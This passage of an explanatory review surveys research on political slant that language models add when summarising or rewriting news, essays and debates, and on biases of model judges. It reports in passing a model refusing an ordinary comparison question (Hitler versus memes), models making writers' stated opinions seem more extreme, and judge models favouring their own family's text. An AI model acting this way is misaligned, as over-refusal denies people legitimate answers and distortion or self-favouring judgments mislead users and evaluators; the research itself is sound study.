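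That explanation may not fully account for Edge's results. Edge also neutralised 53% of right-leaning articles but only 34% of left-leaning ones. It usually introduces its output as a "clear, concise summary", but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" in 6.6% of its summaries of articles favourable to Republicans and 1.9% of those favourable to Democrats. Xia and colleagues conclude that Edge may treat the two kinds of article differently.

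The browsers may also be responding to the outlet's name on the page. They neutralised 62% of right-leaning articles from left-leaning outlets, compared with 42% of those from centrist outlets. However, GPT-5.2 is also more likely to be wrong when it rates an article from a left-leaning outlet as right-leaning, so regression to the mean may explain some of this gap.

### Are the summaries centrist, or is the judge?

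Kennedy and colleagues reported a much stronger pull to the centre. They used 1,000 American news articles, split equally between the AllSides labels of left, centre and right. Nine models summarised each article under four prompts, one each for a faithful, centrist, left-leaning and right-leaning summary. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled the summaries.

xAI's Grok 4 did best with the faithful prompt, but Gemini's labels for its summaries matched the articles' original labels only 44% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Across the prompts, most mismatches were summaries that Gemini labelled centrist. Kennedy and colleagues call this pattern "center-collapse".

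Much of the collapse under the faithful prompt probably comes from the judge. In a separate test, Gemini labelled 12,000 complete articles and had a kappa of 0.205. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

where a is the share of labels that agree and c is the share that would agree by chance. With three equally common labels, c is 1/3, so a is about 0.47. Gemini would therefore match the labels of unedited articles only about 47% of the time, and it too called many slanted articles centrist. A model that returned every article unchanged would score about 47%, which is barely better than Grok's 44%.

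The left and right prompts give better evidence about the writing. Gemini recognised 95% of Grok's left-leaning summaries and 83% of its right-leaning ones, so it can detect slant that is strong enough. It recognised 12% and 7% of the corresponding summaries by Qwen 3, a smaller open model from Alibaba. Grok and Qwen summarised the same articles and Gemini judged both sets, so Qwen's summaries must have been less recognisably partisan.

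For nearly every model, Gemini recognised fewer of the right-leaning summaries than of the left-leaning ones. The models may write weaker conservative prose, or Gemini may be worse at recognising it. Gemini was also one of the nine models, so it judged its own summaries. Human ratings of a few hundred summaries would help to distinguish the two explanations.

Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models cautious and therefore centrist. This is a guess, because they did not compare versions of a model with and without that training.

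Comparing summaries with real partisan coverage is another way to avoid a judge's preference for "center". Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, had four models write neutral summaries of 1,018 reports from centrist outlets. They then used embeddings to compare each summary with articles on the same event from a left-leaning and a right-leaning outlet. Most summaries were about equally similar to both. Gemini's summaries leaned further right than GPT's, but only by 0.005 in cosine similarity, or 0.14 standard deviations. Because the comparison did not include the centrist reports themselves, it shows how the models differ from one another but not how much slant any of them added.

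### Combining articles from both sides

In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) gave 13 open models sets of articles about the same event and asked for one summary of each set. The full collection had 742 articles on 181 events, each covered by left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers. To look for a model's own lean, the researchers used sets with equal numbers of articles from each group.

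A classifier trained to label political text then estimated how much of the output was left, centre or right. Huang and colleagues expected each category to make up about a third of a fair model's output.

| Model | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 41% | 21% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25% | 9% | 66% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 7% | 54% |
| Llama 3 70B | 38% | 5% | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 54% | 7% | 39% |
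| Qwen 2.5 72B | 27% | 22% | 51% |

The largest Gemma and Qwen models (those with the most internal values) leaned further right than the smallest ones, while size made little difference among the Llama models. The centre's share was below a quarter for all 13 models, the opposite of what Kennedy and colleagues found.

A balanced set of articles poses a different problem from a single article. Suppose three reports score −0.6, 0 and +0.6. If the summary takes a quarter of its material from the left-leaning report, a quarter from the centrist one and half from the right-leaning one, it scores

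0.25 × (−0.6) + 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = +0.15

even if the model copies every sentence unchanged. The shift comes from how much the model takes from each source. When a model rewrites one article, it has no opposing report to draw on, so any shift must come from cuts, rewording or material that the model adds itself.

Balanced input is also little help in measuring compression, because every set has an average source score of about zero. A model could lean right on balanced sets and still make a conservative article more moderate.

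Huang and colleagues also tried prompts that asked for fairness, and one with step-by-step guidelines gave the most consistent improvement. But in all three model families, the fairness prompts made the summaries leave out more of the people, places and organisations in the articles, which is one way a summary can avoid favouring anyone.

### Whose speeches does a summary leave out?

Omissions are easier to measure in parliamentary debates because each speech has a named speaker with a known party. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches.

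Ordinary measures of summary quality can fail to detect when a summary attributes opinions to the wrong people. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a debate in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste of money, and Ringo prefers pastries. On BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in two texts, a summary that swapped John's and Paul's opinions scored higher (0.72) than an accurate paraphrase (0.62).

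The researchers' own method scores each speaker separately. Another model, Qwen3, reads only the summary and extracts everything the summary attributes to a given speaker. The researchers compare that extract with the original speech and average the results over the speakers. With this method, the paraphrase correctly scores higher than the swapped summary, at 0.56 against 0.50. Human annotators judged 96% of a sample of Qwen3's extracts accurate.

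The separate scores also distinguish summaries that omit what a speaker said from those that misrepresent it. Recall is low when the summary leaves out much of the speech, and precision is low when the speech doesn't support much of what the summary attributes to the speaker.

The Claude models' summaries kept a larger share of what speakers from left-of-centre parties said (higher recall) than of what other speakers said, after adjusting for when they spoke. Such a gap can create slant even if every sentence in the summary is true. For example, if the left and right speak equally and a summary keeps 30% of what the left said and 20% of what the right said, the left gets 60% of the space.

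How fully a summary covered a speech depended more on when the speech came in the debate than on the speaker's politics. Most models neglected speeches from the middle of a debate, and two small ones, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, left out many of those speakers entirely. Telling the models to give everyone equal attention did not help, but summarising each speech first and then combining the summaries did. Phi-4's fuller coverage of left-of-centre parties became clear only with the second method.

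Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the party gap comes mainly from omission rather than misrepresentation. This result is partly built into their scoring, which gives a summary perfect precision for any speaker it leaves out, because the summary attributes nothing false to that speaker. This raises the precision scores of parties whose members a model often omits, and could hide misrepresentation of the members it does mention.

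The party gap may also reflect language rather than politics. The models represented speeches in other languages less faithfully than speeches in English, and the party comparison does not appear to adjust for language. If party groups differ in the languages their members speak, this could explain some of the gap. Left and right also mean different things in the European Parliament and in Congress, so these results cannot be converted into American slant scores.

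### Changing the slant on purpose

Economists have also used models to slant news deliberately, so that they can vary an article's perspective while keeping its subject fixed. For *News Customization with AI*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025) built TailorMadeTimes, an app that rewrites Associated Press (AP) stories. In one version of their experiment, users could choose a liberal or conservative perspective, among other options.

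OpenAI's GPT-4o models first checked whether an article was suitable for rewriting, then condensed it to a "Regular" version of about 300 words. They wrote the liberal and conservative versions from that one, under instructions not to omit or invent facts. The liberal version would use "estate tax" and the conservative one "death tax". In a story about Republican lawmakers' doubts over a plan to cut the federal government, the conservative version called the doubts "thoughtful concerns" and the plan "ambitious", while the liberal version emphasised criticism of the plan's "potential overreach".

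To check that the facts stayed the same, the researchers extracted factual claims from 59,092 article versions. They had a model label a fact as core if it was needed to reconstruct the main event and its importance. They then used embeddings to match each core fact to the most similar fact in the other version, and had a language model recheck those without a match. The conservative versions kept 96.8% of the Regular versions' core facts, and the liberal ones kept 98.0%. The Regular versions supported about 96% of the core facts in each of the other two. More than 99% of the numbers matched.

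These checks allow supporting details to change. The missing half of Ruth Keller's complaint about the estate tax would probably count as a supporting detail, so a version without it could pass. The checks also compare each version with the Regular one rather than the AP article, so they would not reveal whether the Regular version had already dropped a fact that helped one side.

Chopra and colleagues also showed people pairs of versions without labels and asked, for example, which was more conservative. About 70% correctly picked the political rewrite over the Regular version. If everyone who missed the difference guessed, about 40% noticed it.

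Given the choice, most readers did not want much slant. Democrats spent 24% of their time in the app on the liberal setting, and Republicans 25% on the conservative one. When another group could choose a "Facts Only" setting instead of a political one, they used it 46% of the time. Customisation had no detectable effect on political polarisation or knowledge of the news.

A publisher that uses a language model to change an article's style may also change its slant. In *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to make 13,508 *New York Times* articles more engaging, then had the same model score both versions from 1 to 10 for how politically divisive they were. The median score rose from 6 to 7, and the mean rose from 5.53 to 5.89, or about 0.15 standard deviations. Cheng and colleagues treat a higher score as a stronger lean to the left,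 because the articles ranged from neutral to left-leaning.

They then trained Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, for both goals. They first trained it on pairs of original and more engaging articles. They trained a second model to score divisiveness, using pairs of articles that differed in how divisive they were. The final stage used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make the preferred version in each pair more likely than the rejected one. They adjusted this stage to optimise a weighted sum of the two goals.

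An invented example shows how the weights can change which version wins. Version A scores 9 for engagement and 8 for divisiveness, and version B scores 8 and 5. Each version's total is its weighted engagement score minus its weighted divisiveness score. With weights of 0.8 for engagement and 0.2 for divisiveness, A wins by 5.6 to 5.4. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, B wins by 4.1 to 3.9.

In tests with other language models and human raters, the trained model made articles more engaging without making them significantly more divisive. A version trained only for engagement made them both more engaging and more divisive. Cheng and colleagues also trained a model to favour left-leaning perspectives, so a publisher could use the same method to add slant as easily as to prevent it.

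### Why do the studies disagree?

The most direct conflict is between Kennedy and colleagues, who found too much centrist content, and Huang and colleagues, who found too little. Different scoring models could produce both results from the same summaries. Suppose 300 summaries are split equally between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning. A judge model that labels the centrist summaries correctly but also labels half of the slanted ones as centrist will put 200 summaries, or 67%, in the centre. A classifier that labels every slanted summary correctly but labels 80 of the centrist ones as slanted will put only 20, or 7%, there.

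Gemini is known to overuse the centre label on complete articles, and Huang and colleagues' classifier may underuse it. They compared the classifier's labels for the summaries with publisher ratings of the source articles, which are different measures. Running the classifier on the source articles too would show how much of the shortfall in centre labels exists before the models summarise anything.

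The instructions explain much of the difference between the browser summaries, which became more neutral, and the rewritten *Times* articles, which became more divisive. A browser's default summary has a plain, impersonal style, and Xia and colleagues found that it toned down 56% of the articles that expressed anger. Asking for more engaging prose encourages the opposite. When Cheng and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for less engaging versions of the same articles, the mean divisiveness score fell from 5.53 to 3.09. The articles, model and scorer were the same, so changing the prompt was enough to reverse the result.

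## Which edits does each measure detect, and which do readers notice?

The studies of browser summaries, posts and essays each scored their own texts in their own way, so they can't show how another measure would have scored the same edit. A comparison on a single text can at least show what to expect. The reporter's paragraph about the estate tax cites no experts and gives only one side, so it needs two more sentences:

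> The Senate will vote next week on a bill to repeal the death tax. "They taxed my father's income for fifty years, and now they want to tax his funeral," said Ruth Keller, who raises cattle on land he left her. The tax forces some heirs to sell land to pay it. It also discourages saving, according to an economist at the Heritage Foundation. An economist at the Brookings Institution said that repeal would mainly help the richest families.

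The economists and their remarks are invented too. The table shows how four measures should respond to five edits, each made separately to this version. These are reasoned expectations, not results. "Left" means towards the Democrats, and the stance classifier scores support for repeal.

| Edit | Phrase measure | Citation count | Stance classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Death tax" becomes "estate tax" | Clear move left, because a Republican phrase gives way to a Democratic one | No change, because the experts are the same | Small move against repeal, because its supporters tend to write "death tax" | Small move left, because its training text links each name with a party |
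| "Forces" becomes "may force" | No change, because neither wording is a partisan phrase | No change | Very small move against repeal, because the complaint is weaker | Small move left on a fine scale, none with three labels |
| The Heritage economist disappears | No change, unless the sentence held a tracked phrase | Move left, because only Brookings remains | Move against repeal, because an argument for it is gone | Move left, because the only expert now opposes repeal |
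| The Brookings sentence moves up, ahead of Keller | No change, because counts ignore order | No change | Little or none, because the content is the same | Perhaps a small move left, if the prompt mentions emphasis |
| "According to an economist" becomes "an economist said" | No change, unless the edit breaks up a tracked phrase | No change | Should be none, but style may affect it | Should be none, but style may affect it |

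### Where the measures should disagree

Only the phrase measure should change much when the name changes. The stance classifier's score should not change, since the paragraph takes the same view of repeal under either name. It probably will, because the new wording is a little less like what supporters of repeal write. That is an error in measuring stance, but it happens to be useful for measuring slant.

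Every measure could miss the softened claim. Even Rozado's long lists of partisan phrases are unlikely to include "may force". Tsirtsis and colleagues open their paper with an edit in the opposite direction. An imagined post says AI "might be a useful tool" for personalising education, and the improved version urges everyone to embrace AI for every student. A stance classifier should detect that edit easily because nearly all the words are different, but it has much less evidence when the only change is an added "may".

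A citation count can detect only the loss of the economist, and it needs many articles to do so.

Reversing the order of the two sides should make little difference on a text this short. It could matter more on a long article, because some scorers, such as Boxell and colleagues' model, process only the beginning. Moving one side's case past the cut-off then has the same effect on the score as deleting it.

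Polishing the grammar should not affect any of the measures, but some indirect evidence suggests it could affect a model judge. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, asked four small open models how far they agreed with 239 policy statements, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then reworded the statements while keeping the meaning, for instance from "X should do Y" to "what X should do is Y". Google's Gemma 3 12B typically gave two wordings of the same statement ratings that differed by 0.5 to 0.9 points, compared with 1.6 to 1.75 points for statements on different issues.

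The study measured the models' own opinions, not their ratings of someone else's text, and the larger models were more consistent. Some of the new wordings were also clumsy, which may have affected the models' answers. But if judges are even half as sensitive to sentence structure as these models were, a harmless copy-edit could change the score more than softening the claim does.

### When a judge treats neutral text as left-leaning

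Some model judges also misplace the political centre. Kaeberlein and Alikanhi (2025), in *How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism*, tested a judge adapted from the Media Bias Detector on news articles that people had rated. It was fairly accurate on right-leaning articles but scored almost every neutral article as left-leaning. Overall, it matched people's political ratings on a seven-point scale only 21% of the time. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, also found that models often classed neutral articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content and 2.0% of far-right content.

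Subtracting the source score removes a judge's lean only if the lean is the same for the source and the rewrite. Suppose a model rewrites two articles, one slanted right (+2) and one slanted left (−2), and makes both neutral, so the true average shift is zero. A judge that scores both originals correctly but gives neutral text −1 would record changes of −3 and +1, an average of −1. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the model leans left.

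Researchers could test the expectations in the table by making the five edits by hand in a few hundred articles. They could also make the mirror image of each edit, such as changing "estate tax" to "death tax" or dropping the Brookings economist. An edit and its mirror image should move the score by similar amounts in opposite directions. If they don't, the measure is biased towards one side.

### British writers who seemed more opinionated

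A rewrite can also change what readers think of the writer. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 UK adults each gave their views on three political propositions, drawn from a pool of 100 that was balanced between left and right. For each proposition, the writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. A model (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT) then wrote its own paragraph from the rating, the list or the writer's paragraph.

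The writers edited the model's paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs on 29 attributes without knowing that AI was involved.

With AI, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme in their political opinions on a 100-point scale. "Extreme" means further from the middle in either direction, so this result doesn't show a move to the left or right. Writers also seemed 7.8 points more confident, as well as more optimistic and less angry. Their writing seemed clearer (+9.5) and much more informative (+23.4).

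The effects were smaller when the model started from a finished paragraph. The average change across 20 of the attributes was 10.5 points when the model saw only the agreement rating, 10.2 when it saw the list of reasons, 6.0 when it was asked to "improve" the writer's paragraph and 4.8 when it was asked to "rewrite" it. The 4.5-point rise in extremity is an average over all these tasks, so it probably overstates the effect of editing alone.

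Most writers accepted the changes. They edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, usually lightly, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. In about half of those cases, they said the AI version reflected their opinion better. Yet they disliked the idea of AI making their political views seem more extreme. Their average tolerance for this was 35 on a scale where 50 is ambivalent.

AI made readers' impressions match the writers' own accounts less well, so the strong opinions the models expressed were probably not ones that the writers held but hadn't managed to get across.

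Röttger and colleagues then tried to reduce the effect. Pop-up warnings, including some about AI's tendency to make political opinions seem more extreme, did not reliably change how often 669 new writers edited the AI's text or preferred it. In another experiment, AI made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme by default and 6.2 points when the prompt included an instruction to preserve their stance. This difference could be due to chance.

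Generating several paragraphs and choosing the one whose predicted stance was closest to the writer's own did reduce the effect, to 3.4 points. But writers then preferred the AI version in only 49% of cases, down from 59%, probably because the chosen paragraphs also gained less in clarity and confidence.

Readers' ratings of how extreme a writer was correlated with their ratings of the writer's confidence (0.60) and clarity (0.52), so these qualities are hard to separate. Readers may mistake a well-made argument for a strong opinion. If so, polishing the grammar could change the stance they perceive. Stance classifiers may have a similar weakness.

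### How can AI make essays more neutral and writers more extreme?

The British result seems to conflict with that of Abdulhai and colleagues, who found more neutral essays among heavy AI users in the United States. The most likely reason is that the models were given different material. Every British writer gave the model a position, even if only as a number. The American heavy users had the model generate much of an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and a model that receives only a question like that may well cover both sides. The same model could still state an opinion more firmly than the writer did if it were given one.

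The two studies also measured different things. In the American study, an essay that says with complete certainty that money brings happiness up to a point could count as neutral, although a human reader would find its author very confident.

The British study better shows how AI changes a given person's writing, because it compares two texts by the same writer. The neutral essays may be neutral because the model wasn't given the writers' opinions. Repeating the British experiment but giving the model only the proposition, without the writer's view, would test this directly. If the explanation is right, those paragraphs should be balanced.

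The studies agree that people are willing to accept the result. The American heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied as those who wrote without AI.

When models edited tweets, Tsirtsis and colleagues found that the average shift on most topics was towards one side, which doesn't quite match either result. Many posts against feminism moved towards support, so the models were not only making opinions stronger. The kind of text may explain some of the difference, because the British writers stated clear views on specific proposals, while a model can more easily misread a short, sarcastic tweet. The experiments also used different models, which may have contributed.

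### 180,126 judgments of perceived slant

Readers can also rate political slant directly. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had 24 models answer questions on 30 political topics, then showed the answers in pairs to 10,007 Americans and collected 180,126 judgments. Respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the answers to 18 of the questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven.

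OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's. Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* reports that xAI's Grok came out furthest left instead in a later round, in late summer 2025, so such a ranking can go out of date within months.

Prompting the models to be neutral made their answers seem less slanted. Respondents also thought these answers were better, and Republicans became slightly more interested in using the models.

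All these judgments are of answers written without a source text, so they can't show what the models would add to one. The paired design would suit rewrites well, though. Respondents could see a source text and its rewrite in random order and say which leans further left. Chopra and colleagues made a similar comparison with news stories they had slanted on purpose, and perhaps 40% of people noticed the difference. Unintended slant is probably harder to notice, so a study of ordinary copy-editing would need many readers for each pair.

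### Do readers notice a missing side?

Kaeberlein and Alikanhi compared news articles with AI-edited versions. They chose 11 articles, mainly on politics and social issues, and had GPT-4o edit each one and write its own article on the same topic. Six people rated the texts from −3 (left) to 3 (right), without knowing which were which.

The edited versions of left-leaning articles moved right by a median of 0.71 points, and those of right-leaning articles moved left by 0.75. Some of this movement towards the centre must be regression to the mean, because six people's ratings contain a lot of error, so the edits may compress slant less than these medians suggest. The average shift was almost exactly zero (−0.008). However, if the reported variance of 1.10 is the variance between articles, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.7 points on each side of zero, so the edits could still add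 a substantial lean in either direction.

The raters also found the edited articles slightly more factual than the originals, by 0.3 points on average, even though rewording an article adds no evidence. Articles that GPT-4o wrote from scratch seemed less factual than the originals. Kaeberlein and Alikanhi worry that a calm, polite edit could make misinformation more convincing. This is still a hypothesis because the study used only 11 articles, but it fits the British finding that AI makes writers seem more knowledgeable.

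A larger experiment removed one side of a story on purpose. For *When AI Rewrites the News* (Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), GPT and Grok models rewrote news articles in either a neutral or a highly emotional tone, with either both sides or only one. The researchers showed each rewritten version of one article, about the US disaster agency FEMA, to 45 Americans, and the original to another 45. The table shows how biased each version seemed to its readers, on a scale from 1 to 7.

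| Version | Perceived bias |
|---|---|
| Original | 5.00 |
| Neutral tone, both sides | 4.80 |
| Neutral tone, one side | 5.02 |
| Emotional tone, both sides | 5.36 |
| Emotional tone, one side | 5.16 |

Leaving out one side raised perceived bias by 0.22 points when the tone was neutral and lowered it by 0.20 when the tone was emotional, but neither change was statistically reliable. Tone seemed to matter slightly more, though no two versions differed reliably after correction for multiple comparisons.

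The researchers then told people that AI had altered the article and showed them the original. Those who had read the neutral, one-sided version reported the least distortion, at 4.35 out of 7, and those who had read the neutral version with both sides reported the most, at 4.64. This difference could be due to chance, but even with the original in front of them, people did not clearly identify the versions that had left out one side.

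I would expect that result if omissions are hard to notice, but careless answers could also produce it.

The researchers discarded 115 of the 225 sets of written answers because they were copied, off-topic, too short or plainly AI-generated. Readers also gave the original article about 5 out of 7 for bias and more than 5 for trustworthiness, which suggests that some of them chose high numbers whatever the question. These problems, and the use of only one article, make the experiment weak evidence that readers overlook a missing side.

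None of these experiments isolated a change of name or a reversed order, so we don't know how readers would respond to those two edits to the estate-tax paragraph. Readers would probably sense the softened claim, since the British readers reacted so strongly to confidence, but it is the edit that automatic measures are most likely to miss.

### Is readers' perception the right standard?

Hall argues in *AI's Political Architecture* that the public should judge bias, because contested political questions have no correct answer to measure it against. Hall adds that people are unlikely to trust companies that grade themselves with their own models, and that models' ratings of slant often differ from the public's.

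Slant is worth measuring because it can persuade readers, and its persuasive effect also seems to be linked to what readers perceive. In June 2026, Röttger and colleagues showed 7,996 new readers some of the paragraphs from their main study. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further towards the paragraph's side than the human-written ones did. The difference was 2.87 points where AI had changed readers' impressions most. There was no significant difference where it had changed them least, so changes that readers don't perceive may do little to persuade them.

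One objection is that readers are partisan. Khatiwada and colleagues cite research on the hostile media effect, the tendency of partisans to see balanced coverage as biased against their own side. In Hall's surveys, Republicans saw more left slant than Democrats did in the same answers. Individual readers also often disagree about the same article, as the workers in the Budak study did.

If each reader rates both the source text and the rewrite, any constant lean in the reader's ratings cancels out, and averaging over many readers reduces the noise. Republicans and Democrats might still react to different edits, Republicans to the loss of "death tax" and Democrats to the loss of the Brookings economist, so a study should report the two groups separately.

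It should also avoid telling readers what to look for. *Plausibility Machines* found that explanations of media bias generally made people's ratings more accurate. But when a language model explained the bias in articles that had little or none, people saw more bias than was there.

Omissions are harder to notice, because someone who sees only the rewrite can't know that the Heritage economist was in the original article. Readers do sometimes rate a one-sided text as slanted. Harrison describes an answer from an Alibaba model that called for abolishing the death penalty and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence, and respondents saw it as left-leaning. But the answer also took a side openly, so the rating doesn't show that anyone noticed what was missing. Giving readers both texts would reveal the cut, but newspaper readers never see both.

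A text can also seem neutral but be wrong, as Hall acknowledges. In February 2024, Google's Gemini declined to say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done more harm to society. Changing "forces" to "may force" can create a smaller version of this problem. The new phrase sounds more careful, but if records show that heirs have had to sell land, the edit makes the paragraph less accurate, and readers who don't know the records could still prefer it.

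Readers' perception is the right standard for predicting how people will receive a published text, but not for deciding whether a model treated the source fairly. Judging fairness requires people who know the subject to compare both versions and check what the model removed. Newsrooms should worry most about rewrites that readers find neutral but these checkers find incomplete, because readers won't complain about them.

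## What besides slant can move the score?

Subtracting the source text's score from the rewrite's score removes any error that affects both equally. The remaining errors come from things that rewriting changes, such as prose style, how dated the phrases are, and which names and false claims the text includes.

### Machine style

Language models tend to make text more formal and impersonal when they edit it. When Abdulhai and colleagues asked three models for a general revision of the student essays, the models used 40% to 60% fewer pronouns and 57% to 90% more adjectives. The students' own revisions typically changed the use of any part of speech by less than 5%. Even when the prompt asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%.

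A more formal style can add partisan phrases by accident. A model that changes "if taxes go up" to "in the event of tax increases" adds "tax increases", which is on Rozado's Republican list. One that changes "people who aren't insured" to "people without health insurance" adds "health insurance", which counts as a Democratic phrase. Nobody seems to know whether such accidents favour one party overall.

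A stance classifier could mistake positive wording for support, and the models' general revisions contained 37% to 54% more positive words than the drafts. The revised essays also ended up in a region of the embedding space that contained no human essays, so a classifier built from human texts has no similar examples to compare them with.

To test whether style moves the score, a researcher could have the model rewrite texts with no political content, such as gardening columns, and score them before and after. Any average shift would come from style. This works for classifiers and model judges, but gardening columns contain too few partisan phrases to test a phrase measure. For that, the researcher could re-estimate the phrase weights from equal numbers of original and machine-rewritten speeches by each party. Machine style would then be equally common in both parties' speeches, so it couldn't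 help tell them apart. If the estimate of added slant shrank a lot with the new weights, style probably caused much of the original estimate.

### Phrases from another place or time

Phrases that separate the parties in Congress may not separate left from right elsewhere. The phrase measure that Dutta and colleagues built from congressional speech predicted voting records well but did badly when applied to television.

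The European scores from Casarin and colleagues are another reason for caution. Their estimates of political leaning drew on both text and shared Facebook commenters, and correlated at 0.73 with the outside survey. But the text score was strongly related to the estimated leaning only in Italy. The relation was weak in France and mostly absent in Germany and Spain, so most of the information there must have come from the commenters. A second analysis, of daily data, found a clear relation in France as well.

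Phrase lists also go out of date, which probably explains much of the sudden move to the right in Widmer and colleagues' newspaper scores. When a model rewrites text, it may replace an older phrase with a current one. If the list contains only the older phrase, the rewrite seems less slanted than the original.

A researcher can check for both problems by estimating the phrase weights several times, from different Congresses and from opinion columns whose political side is known, and scoring the same pairs with each set of weights. If the added slant changes sign from one set to another, the phrase measure can't show which way the model leans.

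A model that tends to use common wording can also move the score if one party's phrases are more common in everyday English, as Rozado suspects the Democrats' are. To test this, the researcher could match Republican and Democratic phrases by how common they are in everyday text and compare how many of each remain after rewriting. If the gap disappears after matching, it comes from the model's tendency to use common words, though the rewrites will still contain fewer of one party's phrases.

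### When the judge is also a language model

Like the judge adapted from the Media Bias Detector, the three judges in *PoliticsBench* (2026) seem to misplace the political centre. On a scale where positive scores mean left-leaning, they gave a left-leaning text an average of 50.1, a right-leaning one −62.3 and a balanced one 15.5. But they scored only one text of each kind, so the balanced text may really have leaned left.

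Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) used three judges, one each from Chinese, European and American developers that had not made any of the tested models. The judges agreed closely, but they could all have learned the same associations from similar training data.

Agreement between judges also varies a lot from study to study. Two judges' stance scores correlated at 0.92 in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), while pairs of judges in *Framing the Narrative* (2026) put a response in the same category (for, against or neutral) only 61% to 72% of the time. Human ratings are a better check. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average score from three judges correlated at 0.63 with the average human rating on 100 responses, which were deliberately taken from the condition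 where the judges agreed least.

A judge may also favour text like its own. In *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (Kennedy, Imani and colleagues, 2025), seven small open models each wrote a Democratic and a Republican article on the same topics, then chose the one they preferred without being told which was which. All seven chose the Democratic article more often, between 52% and 76% of the time. They may have preferred its politics, or they may write better Democratic articles.

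When the models could also choose a neutral article, each still picked the Democratic one most often. Yet in a separate test on economic articles, they identified the neutral one 68% to 85% of the time, so a model may recognise a neutral text and still choose a partisan one. Researchers should prompt a judge to say which text leans further left or right, never which is better.

Favouritism is hard to measure because a judge may prefer its own family's writing when that writing is better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four families judge answers by other models from the same families. The obvious method compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the rest. By that method, Qwen favoured its own family by 16 percentage points and Yi, another Chinese model family, showed almost no bias. But Qwen's answers were the strongest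 and Yi's the weakest, so the difference may partly reflect the quality of the answers.

The researchers then compared different judges' support for the same family's answers. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three, while Yi's got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other three. The bias was therefore 7.6 points for both families. Much of it may come from familiarity, since each token of a judge's own family's text was about twice as predictable to it as a token from another family. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

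These were judgments of quality, so the effect on ratings of slant could be smaller. The same design would measure it. Suppose judge A's ratings show that model A, from its own family, moved a set of articles 0.02 to the left and that model B moved them 0.09. Judge B, from model B's family, gives 0.08 for model A and 0.05 for model B. Both judges rated the same rewrites, so real slant can't explain why each gives its own family a lower figure than the other judge does. If both judges have the same bias towards their own family, each understates that family's slant by 0.05, and model B added 0.02 more slant than model A.

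Hiding which model wrote a text is not enough to stop a judge model from favouring its own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, revealing the writer's identity weakened the judges' preference for their own answers by only about 8%. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds that judges can seem to favour themselves when they are only guessing on hard questions. It therefore compares how often a judge picks its own wrong answer with how often it picks a wrong answer by an equally capable model. A study of slant should likewise include a rewriting model from another family that is about as capable as the judge's own model.

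### Names that move the score

A judge that knows where an article comes from may rate the outlet instead of the text. Park and Kim (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models to label news articles as left, center or right, first with no source and then with each of nine outlets' names attached. The names moved the labels of all six main models towards the outlets' known leanings. The labels moved most for articles without a strong slant of their own.

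Even made-up names changed the labels that Qwen 2.5, an open model, assigned. On a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), names that sounded right-wing moved its average label by 0.36 or 0.45, depending on how the researchers made them up. Names that sounded left-wing moved it by −0.04 or −0.28.

If an article begins "Fox News has learned" and its summary drops those words, the outlet's name appears only in the source text given to the judge. The judge could then rate the summary as further left even if nothing else changed. Xia and colleagues' study of browser summaries could have the same kind of error if the outlet's name was in the article text but not in the summary.

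An outlet's name can also change the summary itself. When Park and Kim attached outlet names to articles, the share of negatively described people and organisations in the summaries changed by an average of 12 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. These averages seem to ignore the direction of each change, so ordinary variation between runs would account for part of them.

Party names have similar effects. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) used 200 statements on immigration from Austrian party manifestos. Four models, all now old, labelled each statement as positive, neutral or negative about immigration, once with no party name and once with each of four party names.

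| Party named | Change in the chance of a "positive" label |
|---|---|
| Greens (left) | +13.9 points |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | +6.7 points |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −15.9 points |

The name of the centre-right People's Party also made the labels more negative, but to a lesser degree. Human coders in the original experiment had reacted only to the names of the Greens and the Freedom Party.

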